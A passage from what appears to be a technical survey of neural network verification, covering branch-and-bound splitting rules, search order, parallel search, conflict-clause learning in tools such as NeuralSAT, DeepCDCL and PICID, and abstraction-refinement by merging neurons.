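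Phase splitting must stop once every neuron has a fixed phase, but the size of the network does not limit input splitting in this way. The number of input cuts depends on how close the outputs come to the forbidden region. If the query on [−1, 2] were z ≥ 1/1000, the verifier would need ten successive cuts around x = 0, while one split on neuron 1 would still settle the query. If the worst output lies exactly on the edge of the forbidden region, input splitting may never end.

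*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that input splitting has advantages too. Each piece is an ordinary input box, so the verifier can run the same bounding procedure on it and tighten the ranges of neurons in every layer. No piece is empty, whereas phase splits can produce a combination of phases that no input reaches. A phase split also mainly helps with the layers after the split neuron, because it is harder to work out what the new constraint implies for earlier layers. (β-CROWN's multipliers and Clip-and-Verify both address this.) The old ranges stay valid in each half, so the verifier can save time by reusing them, but the bounds are then looser.

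It is hard to say in general how much a verifier should recompute for each case. Bunel and colleagues compared Planet, an early verifier that builds its relaxation once, with their own reluBaB, which also splits on phases but recomputes the ranges of all hidden neurons in every case by solving linear programs. On the ACAS Xu networks, reluBaB took 1.69 seconds per case and Planet 0.0015 seconds, yet reluBaB solved far more queries. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLU neurons, reluBaB solved none of the easy queries within 100 seconds, because each case took too long.

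The same experiments show that input splitting works better when a network has few inputs. On ACAS Xu, which has five, the team's best input-splitting method, BaBSB, solved 98.4% of 188 queries within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Reluplex used a slower linear programming solver, which explains part of the gap. On a digit image with 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, and halving a single pixel's range barely changes the bounds. BaBSB did much worse than a MIP solver on the digit classifier, even on easy queries.

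Input splitting can be the worse choice even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of a layer nearly duplicate one another, and the input-splitting methods came last on them. Still, tools mostly choose by size. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, the PyRAT team reports splitting inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ones.

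### Choosing the next split

Verifiers choose a split by estimating which one is best. Computing bounds for both halves of every possible split and keeping the best, which researchers in integer programming call full strong branching, is far too slow for a network with thousands of unstable neurons. A slower rule can choose better splits but leaves time for fewer of them, a trade-off that *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) makes explicit.

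When a network has few inputs, a verifier can try splitting each one. BaBSB tries halving each input's range in turn, computes quick bounds for both halves, and splits the input whose worse half has the best bound. ReluVal, another early verifier, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each input (*When to Trust AI*, 2023).

For neurons, the standard starting point is the score from BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues also introduced. It estimates how much the output bound would improve if the verifier split on a given neuron. Let l and u be the bounds on the neuron's input, d its bias, and r = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's top side. Let ν be the multiplier that the neuron receives in a backward pass, with a positive sign if raising h moves the output towards the forbidden region. The score is

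s = | min(r·ν·d, (r − 1)·ν·d) − (u·l/(u − l))·max(ν, 0) |.

The triangle adds slack to the output bound equal to its height, −u·l/(u − l), multiplied by ν, and a split removes this slack. The part with d estimates how the bias's contribution changes when the slope r becomes 0 or 1. The score is crude because it ignores all effects on earlier layers, but one backward pass computes it for every neuron in the network.

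In the running example, neurons 1 and 2 both have l = −1, u = 1 and no bias, so their triangles have height ½. Neuron 1 raises z, with ν = 1, and its score is ½. Neuron 2 lowers z, so max(ν, 0) = 0 and its score is 0. The estimates are exact here, since splitting on neuron 1 lowers the bound from ½ to 0 and splitting on neuron 2 doesn't lower it.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such scores only to draw up a shortlist. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), which introduced the rule, proceeds in three steps:

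1. Change BaBSR's score so that it rewards splits that help in both halves, and take the top neuron of each layer.
2. Add the top neuron of each layer according to a simpler score, the height of the triangle times max(ν, 0).
3. Compute real bounds for both halves of every candidate, using fast backward propagation, and choose the candidate whose worse half has the best bound.

The shortlist has at most two neurons per layer, so the trial bounds take little time. Judging a split by its worse half helps avoid lopsided splits. In the VeriStable example by Duong and colleagues, a split closed one half but raised the output difference in the other only from −0.0942 to −0.0941, so the verifier still had to search that half.

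Marabou's own rule for choosing which neuron to split, called "pseudo-impact", uses the sum of infeasibilities. In a solution of the relaxation, a neuron's h can exceed ReLU(b), and the sum adds up these gaps over all neurons. If it reaches zero, every ReLU constraint holds and the solution is a genuine counterexample. In the running example, the relaxation's best solution has h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0 at x = 0, so the sum is ½, all from neuron 1. Marabou's DeepSoI procedure tries to reduce the sum. The pseudo-impact rule estimates how strongly each neuron affects the sum and splits on the neuron with the largest estimate (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*).

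Davis and colleagues propose looking further ahead by simulating two levels of splits for each of 10 or 15 candidates and scoring the results. In Marabou, a split that stabilises *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so five in each half (about 2.3) scores higher than nine in one and one in the other (about 0.8). The simulation takes a lot of computation, so the verifier uses it only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice would duplicate work in everything below. The simulation also sometimes fixes a neuron's phase without any split on it, because a bound that holds in both simulated halves holds in the undivided case too.

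Splits tend to improve the bounds less as the search gets deeper, so the verifier sometimes does better to tighten its bounds before splitting again. BaDNB, the verifier in which FSB first appeared, tracks how much splitting improves the bounds and compares this with what extra optimisation steps would achieve in the same computing time. When the extra steps are expected to help more, it switches to computing tighter bounds.

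### How much the choice matters

The choice of splitting rule can change the size of the tree several-fold. On 20 of the ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB visited about a tenth as many cases as a version that computed bounds the same way but always halved the longest input range. The newer FSB rule more than halved β-CROWN's number of cases on the oval20 "Base" network.

A smaller tree doesn't always mean more solved queries. The next table shows how many queries Marabou solved in the tests by Davis and colleagues, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. NAP queries describe their input regions by patterns of neuron activation, NN4Sys networks come from computer systems, and the MNIST networks classify handwritten digits.

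| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

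Neither of Marabou's older rules is always better. BaBSR solved 53 more queries than pseudo-impact on the deep, narrow network, and 35 fewer on the network with two wide layers. Lookahead's largest gain was 57%, on NAP, where most queries still went unsolved. It made almost no difference on the wide MNIST networks. Its extra work slowed one easy NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but cut the time for a hard NN4Sys query from 538 to 66 seconds.

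In α,β-CROWN, lookahead was compared with FSB, which already simulates one level of splits. Across six image classifiers, lookahead raised the number of UNSAT queries solved by search from 411 to 413, with average speedups of 15% to 24%. The speedups are useful, but the results suggest that most of the benefit for these networks comes from the first level of trial bounds.

Scores can also become less reliable during a search. On the smaller digit classifier, BaBSR clearly beat a MIP solver on easy queries but fell slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that after many splits, BaBSR's rough estimates no longer reflect the real improvements. BaBSR also scored splits poorly on their networks with near-duplicate neurons, because splitting one neuron nearly fixes its duplicates too, while the score is computed as if everything else stayed the same.

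### The order of exploration

Besides choosing how to split a case, the verifier must choose which open case to take next. The plain version of branch and bound in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a first-in, first-out queue, which works through the tree level by level. Bunel and colleagues take the case with the worst bound, where the output might reach furthest into the forbidden region.

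The order in which a verifier explores cases can greatly affect how long a SAT query takes, because the search stops at the first counterexample. The verifier may finish after a handful of cases if it starts in the right part of the tree, but it may first have to refute thousands of cases with no counterexample if it starts elsewhere.

On an UNSAT query, the verifier must refute every leaf, so the order in which it takes cases doesn't change how many it processes. For example, a tree with four leaves has seven nodes, and the verifier has to process all seven. This holds as long as the bounds and the splitting rule depend only on the case at hand. Order has some effect in tools that carry information from one case to another, for example as conflict clauses, which is why GCP-CROWN takes its easiest cases first. Order also affects memory. Working level by level can leave a whole level of cases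 open at once, while depth-first search keeps only about one waiting case per level.

A single counterexample is enough to settle a SAT query, so many tools look for one before they build any tree. The usual method is a gradient attack. It starts from an allowed input, computes which small change would move the output fastest towards the forbidden region, takes a step in that direction and, if necessary, moves the input back into the allowed set. It repeats this many times, often from several starting points. A failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, because the steps can get stuck at an input where no small change helps.

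In the tests by Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first ran an attack, then tried to prove the property by bounds alone, and began to split only if both failed. With FSB as its splitting rule, it solved 617 queries on the six image classifiers. The attack or the initial bounds settled 206 of these, or a third. On one residual network for CIFAR-10 images, they settled 40 out of 59. The splitting rule has no effect on such queries, so comparisons that include them make the rules look more alike than they are.

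### Searching in parallel

Open cases are independent subqueries, so a verifier can process many of them at once in batches on a GPU. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, BaDNB takes the open cases with the worst bounds, between 100 and 1,600 of them depending on the experiment. It chooses a split for each and then computes bounds for all the resulting halves together, up to 3,200 of them. The optimisation for each half starts from the multipliers found for its parent. If the verifier also updates the ranges of hidden neurons, a single round can involve up to 45,000 bound computations.

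A sequential verifier that follows one branch has to backtrack when it reaches a dead end. With batching, VeriStable puts both halves of a split on its list and processes them at the same time, so it doesn't need to backtrack. This wastes no work on an UNSAT query, since the verifier would have to visit both halves anyway. But a GPU is only worth using when the tree is large. The search begins with one case, and even if every case splits in every round, there are only 1,024 cases after ten rounds.

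CPU-based verifiers such as Marabou use split-and-conquer. The verifier divides the query into several simpler subqueries and puts them in a queue. Worker processes take subqueries from the queue, and each worker runs its own complete search. This suits simplex and SAT solving because the workers don't have to perform the same operation at the same time. Dividing the work evenly is difficult. Some subqueries may take seconds and others hours, and the verifier can answer UNSAT only once every subquery is found to be UNSAT.

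PICID extends Marabou's version of the technique. Isac and colleagues give each worker its own SAT solver and copy of the theory solver. The verifier simplifies the query once, before dividing it, and the workers don't simplify it further. A given true/false variable therefore stands for the same neuron's phase in every worker, which lets PICID later merge their proofs.

Parallel search on CPUs remains competitive for some purposes. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the first two places on machines with GPUs, but PyRAT came third on a machine with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU.

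## Learning from refuted cases

In the searches described so far, a verifier keeps nothing from a refutation after closing the case. This can waste a lot of work, because a refutation may depend on only two or three of the phases fixed in a case, and the same combination may appear in hundreds of other cases, each of which the verifier refutes from scratch. Some verifiers therefore record the combination as a conflict clause and skip every later case that contains it. The idea comes from SAT solving, where it greatly increased the size of problems that solvers can handle. It's less clear how much it helps with neural networks.

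### DPLL(T) and clause learning

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether any assignment makes it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each made of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". Most solvers descend from DPLL, an algorithm from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Modern ones also use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds new clauses to the formula whenever a branch of the search fails. DPLL(T) extends the method to formulas about, for example, real numbers by pairing the SAT solver with a theory solver (the T in the name).

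Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, adapt this method to ReLU networks in their tool NeuralSAT. Each hidden neuron i gets a variable vᵢ, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The search repeats these steps:

1. **Unit propagation.** If every literal of a clause except one is false, the remaining literal must be true. Given the clause "v₁ or v₂" and v₁ = false, the solver sets v₂ to true. This may trigger further steps of the same kind.
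2. **Theory check.** The theory solver takes the phases fixed so far and tries to refute the case. NeuralSAT first solves a linear program, then tightens the input ranges and passes bounds through the layers. If the bounds leave another neuron only one possible phase, the solver fixes that phase too, which is called theory propagation.
3. **Decision.** If there is no contradiction, the solver chooses an undecided neuron and guesses its phase. It numbers its decisions, and this number is the decision level. Anything that follows from a decision by propagation belongs to the same level.
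4. **Conflict analysis.** If there is a contradiction, the solver works backwards to the phases that caused it and adds a clause that forbids them in combination.
5. **Backjumping.** The solver undoes its decisions back to the second most recent level in the new clause. Only one literal of the clause is still open at that point, so unit propagation fixes it at once. A clause with a single literal sends the search back to level 0, where no decisions remain. A contradiction at level 0 means that the answer is UNSAT.

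The solver can also restart by dropping all its decisions and trying a different order. It keeps the learned clauses, since they follow from the query regardless of those decisions.

An example from Duong and colleagues shows how conflict analysis works. The solver has four clauses about five neurons, A to E:

- A is inactive, or B is active
- A is inactive, or C is active, or E is active
- B is inactive, or D is active
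- C is inactive, or D is inactive

The solver has made E inactive at level 3, and at level 6 it makes A active. Unit propagation then makes B, D and C active, which violates the last clause. The analysis starts from this violated clause and replaces each propagated phase with the reasons for it. C is active because A is active and E is inactive. D is active because B is, and B is active because A is. This leaves the clause "A is inactive, or E is active". The solver jumps back to level 3, where E was set, and discards the decisions at levels 4 and 5, which had nothing to do with the conflict. E is still inactive at level 3, so the new clause forces A to be inactive without a guess.

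They also trace the full loop on a network with two hidden neurons:

- x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and NeuralSAT must prove that the output x₅ is never positive. The initial bounds give only x₅ ≤ 1, so the solver assumes that x₄'s neuron is inactive. The upper bound on x₅ drops to −1, which refutes this case, and the solver learns that the neuron must be active. It returns to level 0 and gets x₅ ≤ 0.5, which is still too high. The new bounds also put x₃ at 0.5 or more, so theory propagation makes x₃'s neuron active as well. With both neurons active, the network is linear and its highest output is −0.5, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT after a single decision.

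### Which phases belong in the clause

The usefulness of a clause depends on which phases it includes. Suppose the running example has two more neurons, 4 and 5, which have their own inputs and no effect on z. The verifier splits on these neurons before neuron 1 and skips the bound tightening that would settle the query without any split. A good splitting rule would avoid neurons 4 and 5 in such a small network, but similar, less obvious mistakes are hard to avoid in a network with thousands of neurons.

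Plain branching gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. The verifier repeats the same two refutations, one with neuron 1 active and one with it inactive, for each of the four phase combinations of neurons 4 and 5.

Suppose a clause-learning solver has made all three neurons active, and the theory solver refutes this case. The simplest clause negates every decision: "neuron 4 is inactive, or neuron 5 is inactive, or neuron 1 is inactive". This clause is true, but it excludes only one of the eight combinations, which the search has just ruled out. With clauses like this, the solver still needs eight refutations.

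A better clause comes from the refutation itself. If neuron 1 is active, then a₁ ≤ 0. Adding up the equations of the encoding with suitable multipliers, which form a Farkas vector, gives

a₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z = 0.

But a₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ 0 and z ≥ ¼, so the left side is at most −¼, which is a contradiction. Of these four bounds, only a₁ ≤ 0 comes from a decision, and the rest come from the query. The contradiction doesn't involve neurons 4 and 5. The clause is therefore "neuron 1 is inactive", which excludes half of all combinations.

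The solver jumps back to level 0 and fixes neuron 1 as inactive, so h₁ ≤ 0. The equations now give

h₁ − a₂ − a₃ − z = 0,

and the left side is again at most −¼. There are no decisions left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT after two refutations.

### From Reluplex to PICID

Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, were the first verifiers to treat network verification as a problem for this kind of solver. Giving every ReLU to the SAT solver as a choice between two linear pieces quickly produces too many combinations to handle. According to Duong and colleagues, both tools moved these choices into the theory solver, which splits only when it has to, and so lost most of the benefit of clause learning.

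This describes Reluplex well, since it repairs most ReLU violations numerically, but it seems unfair to Planet. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *DEEPCDCL* that Planet's SAT solver chooses which neuron to split, and they took one of their methods for finding conflict clauses from Planet. Isac and colleagues also count Planet among the tools that learn non-trivial clauses. Liu and colleagues do criticise Planet because its SAT solver chooses neurons without using what is known about the network, and because it makes too little use of how each split changes the bounds.

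The later tools differ mainly in what the numerical part returns after it refutes a case.

| Tool | Boolean part | Numerical part | Source of the conflict clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | SAT solver | Linear programming | Repeated linear programs |
| NeuralSAT | Its own DPLL search | Linear programming, and bounds from an abstraction | Analysis of the decisions and propagations |
| DeepCDCL | The solver Z3 | Marabou | The whole refuted path, then repeated linear programs in separate threads |
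| PICID | The SAT solver CaDiCaL | Marabou | The proof of the refutation |

**NeuralSAT.** The Boolean part sends the current phases to the theory solver, which checks every undecided neuron and returns any phases that its bounds imply. SMT (SAT solving with theories) researchers consider such exhaustive checks inefficient, but in NeuralSAT they add only about 4% to the running time on average. When the theory solver refutes a case, it reports only that the case is impossible, without listing the bounds it used. Conflict analysis can leave out phases that followed from other phases, but it cannot detect that a decision was irrelevant to the arithmetic. In the example with neurons 4 and 5, it would produce the long clause.

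**DeepCDCL.** Liu and colleagues shorten clauses by elastic filtering, which works on the linear program of a refuted path:

1. Give each decision on the path a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates that decision.
2. Find the solution with the smallest total slack.
3. Take the decision with the largest slack and enforce it by setting its slack to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the linear program has no solution. The enforced decisions form the conflict clause.

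In the example, the decision that neuron 1 is active becomes a₁ ≤ s₁, where s₁ is its slack. A violation with z = ¼ requires s₁ = ¼ but no slack for the decisions on neurons 4 and 5. When the solver enforces neuron 1's decision, the program becomes infeasible, so the clause is again "neuron 1 is inactive".

Finding this clause took two linear programs, and finding one that needs ten enforced decisions would take about eleven. Liu and colleagues found this too slow to do inside the search, so DeepCDCL has two groups of threads. Solver threads search for an answer and put refuted paths into a shared pool, while analyser threads take the latest paths from the pool and look for shorter clauses. The solver threads collect new clauses at the start of each round, so a good clause can arrive after the search has already gone through the cases it would have excluded. Elastic filtering can also fail,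 because the linear program it starts from may be too loose to refute the path even with every decision enforced. DeepCDCL tests for this first and gives up on such paths.

**PICID.** Isac and colleagues get the clause without solving any further linear programs. Marabou's proof for a refuted case is a weighted sum of equations, like the two in the example. Each variable with a positive coefficient contributes its upper bound, and each variable with a negative coefficient contributes its lower bound. PICID checks where each of these bounds came from:

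- If the bound belongs to the original query, it adds nothing to the clause.
- If the bound comes from a decision, PICID adds the negation of that decision.
- If the bound comes from a bound-tightening lemma, PICID puts the lemma on a list, removes the lemmas that the refutation doesn't need, and applies the same procedure to the proof of each remaining lemma.

Each lemma has a number that records when the verifier derived it, and its proof may use only earlier lemmas, so the procedure must end. PICID also stores the clause it finds for each lemma, so it analyses each lemma at most once.

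The running example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the solver decides that neuron 2 is active, so a₂ ≤ 0. The equations give b₁ = a₂ − h₂, so b₁ ≤ 0, and a lemma then gives h₁ ≤ 0. The verifier refutes the case with the earlier equation h₁ − a₂ − a₃ − z = 0. The only bound in it that doesn't come from the query is h₁ ≤ 0, but the solver made no decision about neuron 1's phase. PICID traces the lemma back to a₂ ≤ 0, which came from the decision on neuron 2, and learns the clause "neuron 2 is inactive".

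PICID connects Marabou to CaDiCaL through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface between SAT solvers and theory solvers. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou when it fixes a phase, opens a new decision level or jumps back, and Marabou tightens or restores its bounds accordingly. CaDiCaL can also request further phases that the bounds imply, the next neuron to split, and a check of a complete assignment. Marabou chooses the neuron by combining its own splitting rule with VSIDS, a standard SAT-solver rule that favours variables from recent conflicts.

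When CaDiCaL requests the reason for a phase that Marabou supplied, Marabou builds a reason clause with the same proof analysis. It sends reason clauses and conflict clauses to CaDiCaL one literal at a time. The interface is standard, so another SAT solver that supports it could in principle replace CaDiCaL. Isac and colleagues believe that no earlier neural network verifier had implemented this interface.

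### Clauses as cutting planes

A clause has no effect until only one of its literals is still open. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get more out of refuted cases by turning them into linear cuts, which can tighten bounds earlier. Their method is called BICCOS. It uses the phase variables pᵢ of the exact encoding (1 for active, 0 for inactive, and anything in between in the relaxation). If a refuted case has the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

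Σᵢ∈P pᵢ − Σᵢ∈N pᵢ ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The left side can reach |P| only if every neuron has the phase it had in the refuted case, so the cut excludes this combination and no other. If neurons 1 and 3 can't both be inactive, for example, the cut is p₁ + p₃ ≥ 1. It also excludes fractional values such as p₁ = p₃ = 0.3, so it can improve the bounds before the verifier has split on either neuron.

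The short clause from the running example becomes p₁ ≤ 0. The exact encoding contains h₁ ≤ u·p₁, so h₁ must be 0, and the relaxation proves z ≤ 0 for the whole query without a split. The long clause becomes p₁ + p₄ + p₅ ≤ 2, which leaves the bound on z at ½ at this stage, because the relaxation's worst solution has p₁ = ½ and can also set p₄ and p₅ to ½, for a total of 1½. The same is true of any cut with two or more phases, because setting every phase variable to ½ always satisfies it.

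BICCOS tries to shorten its cuts. It scores each neuron on a refuted path by its influence on the result and drops neurons that seem unnecessary for the refutation. It also builds many shallow search trees before the main search, because cases refuted after only a few splits give cuts with few neurons.

A cut learned in one case is valid for the whole query, so every case can use the same list. But GCP-CROWN, which BICCOS uses to compute its bounds, originally could not handle a cut whose phase variables have become constants after a split. Rewriting the cuts for each case would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues extended the bound computation to account for the splits, which leaves the shared list unchanged. BICCOS also no longer depends on a MIP solver for its cuts. If the network is large, such a solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

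### Reusing clauses for related queries

Many tasks need a series of queries about one network. For instance, a user may run a verifier at one radius after another to find how far an image can change before the network classifies it differently. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse clauses learned in earlier queries.

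Reusing clauses from query 1 in query 2 is sound only if query 2 refines query 1. This means that both queries concern the same network, and that query 1 allows every input query 2 allows and forbids every output query 2 forbids. To see why refinement is enough, suppose a clause from query 1 rules out some combination of phases, but an input allowed in query 2 produces both that combination and a forbidden output. The same input would then be a counterexample to query 1 with the same phases, which contradicts the clause.

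A clause learned from one query can be reused for a stricter query, but not always for a looser one. In the running example, the clause "neuron 1 is inactive" follows from the query z ≥ ¼. It remains valid for z ≥ ½, because every output that satisfies z ≥ ½ also satisfies z ≥ ¼. It fails for z ≥ 0, because x = ½ makes neuron 1 active and gives z = 0.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and used CaDiCaL to manage the clauses. At the start of a query, Marabou loads all the clauses that the refinement condition allows. In each case, it first computes bounds as usual, then gives the current phases to CaDiCaL, which may find that they contradict a clause or imply further phases. When Marabou refutes a case itself, it records the phases on the path as a new clause.

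The experiments covered three tasks. The last column of the table shows how often the inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase, averaged per task.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded | Effects of inherited clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the robust radius of digit images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the inputs of hard spacecraft-control queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
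| Finding which pixels determine a traffic sign's class | 848.5 pixels left | 844.2 pixels left | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The verifier searches for the robust radius by repeatedly halving an interval of possible radii. Clauses learned at one radius can be reused only at smaller radii. After an UNSAT answer, the search tries only larger radii, so the clauses from that run cannot be reused. All the reuse comes from queries that ended in SAT or a timeout.

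Input splitting suits the method better. Marabou first tries a query for up to five seconds. If it runs out of time, it halves the widest input range and gives both halves all the clauses from the failed attempt. Each half can reuse the clauses because it is a refinement of the original query. The average time fell by almost half on these queries, which come from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The average leaves out the 189 of 680 queries that Marabou solved without splitting the inputs.

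Reusing clauses helped very little in the pixel task, which is to find a smallest set of pixels that fixes the predicted class whatever values the other pixels take. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced clauses that later queries could use, and the final sets for those images were only about 0.5% smaller. The version with reuse tended to reach a given set size sooner, though it was slightly slower for about the first 20 seconds.

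The running time nearly halved with only 1.7 effects per task. This is surprising but possible, because a single effect near the top of the tree can remove a great many cases. The implementation also keeps the encoded network in memory between queries. If the version without reuse doesn't, this would account for part of the gain. Elsaleh and colleagues don't shorten their clauses, so the recorded phases can include irrelevant ones. This may explain why about a hundred clauses have so few effects. PICID's proof analysis might help shorten the clauses, since both tools are built on Marabou.

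### How much learning helps

We have little direct evidence that clause learning makes verifiers faster, because most experiments change several things at once. Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 60 hard queries about CIFAR image classifiers. Allowing up to three restarts raised the number of solved queries by 20, or 53%, and reduced the median number of decisions by 9%. Both versions of the tool learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, although it was meant to measure both clause learning and restarts. Some of the gain could come from trying a different order of splits. The team argues plausibly that restarts would do little without learned clauses, but it didn't test restarts without them.

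α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the same queries and NeuralSAT solved 58, although α,β-CROWN learned no clauses at the time. The selection of queries worked against α,β-CROWN, because the team had removed every problem that it or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. The result shows that a verifier can do without clause learning if it computes good bounds quickly. NeuralSAT was an early prototype that its developers hadn't tuned for each benchmark, so learning may still be useful.

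The comparison with Marabou is also hard to interpret. NeuralSAT's developers attribute its much better results on large networks to clause learning, but Marabou couldn't run on those networks, and NeuralSAT also used bounds computed on a GPU. On ACAS Xu and a set of digit classifiers, which both tools could handle, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 173 properties and NeuralSAT proved 171.

DeepCDCL comes closer to a fair test, because it uses Marabou as its numerical part. On ACAS Xu it apparently solved 47 more UNSAT queries than Marabou alone, and 11 queries ran more than 100 times as fast. On digit classifiers it solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues attribute the SAT result to search order, because a DeepCDCL thread that enters a part of the tree with no counterexample stays there until it has refuted all of it, while Marabou's threads spread out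 more widely. In one UNSAT query they traced, DeepCDCL visited 17 cases and Marabou 179. However, DeepCDCL also splits the inputs a limited number of times and uses simpler data structures, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these changes from those of clause learning.

The best evidence for clause learning probably comes from PICID, which Isac and colleagues compared with a version of Marabou that writes the same kind of proof. PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on UNSAT queries, depending on the benchmark. Results for SAT queries were mixed, which makes sense because clauses help a solver finish a refutation but don't necessarily lead it to a counterexample. PICID also has a new splitting rule and the other features of CaDiCaL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning.

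Clause length is a more basic problem. On NeuralSAT's largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments, but that number is so large mainly because the network is large. It is only 1 in 2¹⁶ of all assignments, or about 1 in 65,000. If the 16 literals are simply the decisions on one path, the clause excludes nothing beyond a case the verifier has already closed. A clause is useful only if it leaves out some of those decisions, or if the verifier restarts and would otherwise reach the same combination again.

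Learning also fits poorly with the way GPUs work. A CDCL solver refutes one case, learns a clause and jumps back before choosing the next one, but a GPU needs thousands of cases at once. VeriStable, Duong and colleagues' parallel successor to NeuralSAT, processes a batch of cases independently and collects the learned clauses when the whole batch is finished. The cases then need no coordination, but a clause learned from one can't help any other in the same batch. The larger the batch, the more of the tree a verifier has already processed by the time a clause becomes available. Sharing is difficult on CPUs too. PICID's parallel workers don't exchange clauses, so one worker may have to derive a clause that another has already learned.

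Learned cuts avoid much of this difficulty because a GPU can apply one shared list of cuts to every case in a batch during the normal bound computation. α,β-CROWN, which previously did not learn from refuted cases, now includes BICCOS and learns cuts this way. BICCOS brought a small gain in the Clip-and-Verify tests.

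## Abstraction-refinement: solving a simpler problem first

Learned clauses and cuts save work in a search over the full network. A verifier can also save work by first running the query on a simplified network, built so that an UNSAT answer also holds for the original. It restores detail only if the simplified network is too coarse to settle the query. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so a network with half the neurons may take far less than half the time to verify.

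Researchers use the word "abstraction" for two kinds of simplification. A relaxation keeps every neuron but loosens the relation between its input and output, as the triangle relaxation does for ReLU. An abstract network has fewer neurons than the original, but they are still ordinary ReLU neurons, so an existing verifier can usually check the network without being modified. Tools often combine the two, because verifiers normally relax the neurons of an abstract network as well.

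With either kind, a SAT answer may not carry over to the original network. The counterexample may be spurious, meaning the original network's output for the same input is allowed.

### The refinement loop

The standard way to deal with spurious counterexamples is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs, and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) sets out the version for neural networks:

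1. Build an abstract network from the original.
2. Run a verifier on the abstract network, with the same allowed inputs and forbidden outputs.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, return UNSAT for the original query.
4. If the answer is SAT, run the original network on the counterexample. If the output is forbidden there too, return SAT.
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Restore some of the lost detail and go back to step 2.

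The loop must end if the verifier in step 2 is complete. Each refinement restores part of the original network, so after finitely many rounds the verifier checks the original, where no counterexample can be spurious.

In an early use of abstraction-refinement, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) relaxed the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to ReLU, by enclosing its curve in a collection of rectangles. They refined the rectangles after each spurious counterexample. Their method could handle only a few dozen neurons.

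### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz apply the loop to the network itself in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). Later work calls their tool CEGAR-NN. It handles queries of the form y > c, where y is the network's only output. Adding a few neurons can convert other queries to this form. For example, to forbid outputs with y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, one can add the neurons ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and forbid their sum from being positive.

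The abstract network must have an output at least as large as the original's for every allowed input. If its output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

To get such a network, the tool has to know whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different paths. The tool therefore replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, all with the same incoming weights, and divides the outgoing weights among them:

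- It separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones.
- Working backwards from the output, it separates connections to neurons that raise the output from connections to neurons that lower it.

Each copy then either only raises the output or only lowers it. The new network computes the same function as the original, but it can have four times as many hidden neurons.

The tool can now merge two neurons if they are in the same layer, have outgoing weights of the same sign and affect the output in the same direction. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

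Take a network with inputs x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [½, 1] and output

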